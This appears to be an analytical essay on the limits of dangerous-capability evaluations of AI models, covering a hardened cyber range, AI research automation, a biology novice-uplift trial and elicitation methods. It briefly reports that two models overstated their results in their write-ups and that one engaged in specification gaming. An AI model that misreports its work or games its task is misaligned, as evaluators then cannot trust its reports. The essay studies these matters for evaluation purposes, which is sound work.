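AISI's conditions made the test easier than a real attack in some ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, that no human defenders were responding, and that some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. The network was also small and used no cloud services. The successes therefore don't show that these models could break into a typical company. However, better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, so Sol's failures don't show that it would have failed with a skilled person guiding it.

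Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The same model later got through AISI's hardened network in every run it finished. Both findings can be right because the targets were different, but a developer who assumed that Irregular's finding applied to all well-protected networks would have been wrong.

OpenAI had rated Sol High rather than Critical, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with that rating, but they did not predict the next model's performance. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

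### Was a missing idea the only obstacle?

Safety evaluators also test whether models can do AI research, because a model that could improve AI without human help might advance it faster than people could make it safe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments but failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

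Two newer models that already knew of the method did better than the earlier ones but still fell short, so lacking the right idea can't have been the only obstacle. The newer models may also have had trouble working out the details or choosing good experiments. Similarly, models on the Tower of Hanoi kept failing after researchers gave them the method.

The comparison can't show how much knowing the idea helped, because the newer models may have been better at research anyway. Knowing of a method can also mean anything from having read a full description to having seen a one-line summary. A better test would give Sol and Fable 5 a complete description of the method. They had mainly lacked the idea if they then matched the human result, but a better idea would not have been enough if they still fell well short.

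Sol and Fable 5 overstated their results in their write-ups, so an evaluator who relied on those write-ups would have overestimated the models instead of underestimating them.

A score of 2% on one problem also doesn't show that a model can't have useful new ideas. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task in which models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Fable found ways to improve on the best existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't and mostly made small changes to an older one, such as shortening the training schedule. Research problems differ so much that repeating one many times can't replace testing several.

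### Did the models fail, or the people using them?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks based on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three main tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

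This difference isn't significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. If the models had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those who didn't, although this difference was not quite significant. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

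Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. Refusals are less likely to explain the result because the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, were off, though a model can still refuse without a classifier.

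The participants may also have failed to get the best out of the models. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice wrong answers or know what to ask next. Models do very well on biology benchmarks, but experts wrote the benchmark questions.

The people who used the models most didn't do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. We might expect them to have done best if skill in using models were the main obstacle. But people who use a model a lot don't necessarily use it well, and those who were stuck may have used the models more, which would hide some of the benefit.

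The tasks may also have depended on skills that are hard to learn from text, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In a separate experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. So models can help novices, at least when they don't have to do the work by hand. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that physical skill was the obstacle in the laboratory.

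Adding a group with a coach who is good at prompting but knows no biology could separate the models' limits from the users'. If that group did much better, the other participants were getting less from the models than they could have. A coach who knew biology would spoil the test by supplying the missing knowledge. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

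### Average use and best effort

People who think that safety tests exaggerate the danger can also point to this trial. An evaluator may use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, build special tools for it and count one success in many attempts as a pass. Hardly any ordinary users will get results like that. If governments and developers treat such scores as a description of everyday use, they may restrict a model more than its effects justify, and legitimate researchers may lose useful help.

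Researchers who want to know what typical users gain from a model should give ordinary people the released product, with its safeguards on, and report the average. To learn whether anyone could use the model to do serious harm, they should instead look for the most that a skilled and determined person could get from it. If 100 million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them can bring out a dangerous ability, 1,000 people can do so, but the average would barely change. Those people could also share a working prompt with others.

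What counts as "best effort" depends on who might misuse the model. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A criminal with a subscription can try many prompts but usually can't retrain the model, whereas someone who has stolen it can. A test designed for one of these threats may overestimate or underestimate the other.

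Counting a model as capable if it succeeds once in many attempts also suits some dangers better than others. A hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, because it gives access to the system. A novice who gets twenty different answers about a laboratory procedure may be able to find the right one only by trying them, which could take months. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when that matches the threat, as it does in coding. It also suggests weaker alternatives, such as self-consistency, which means taking the answer the model gives most often. A novice could do that without knowing which answer is right.
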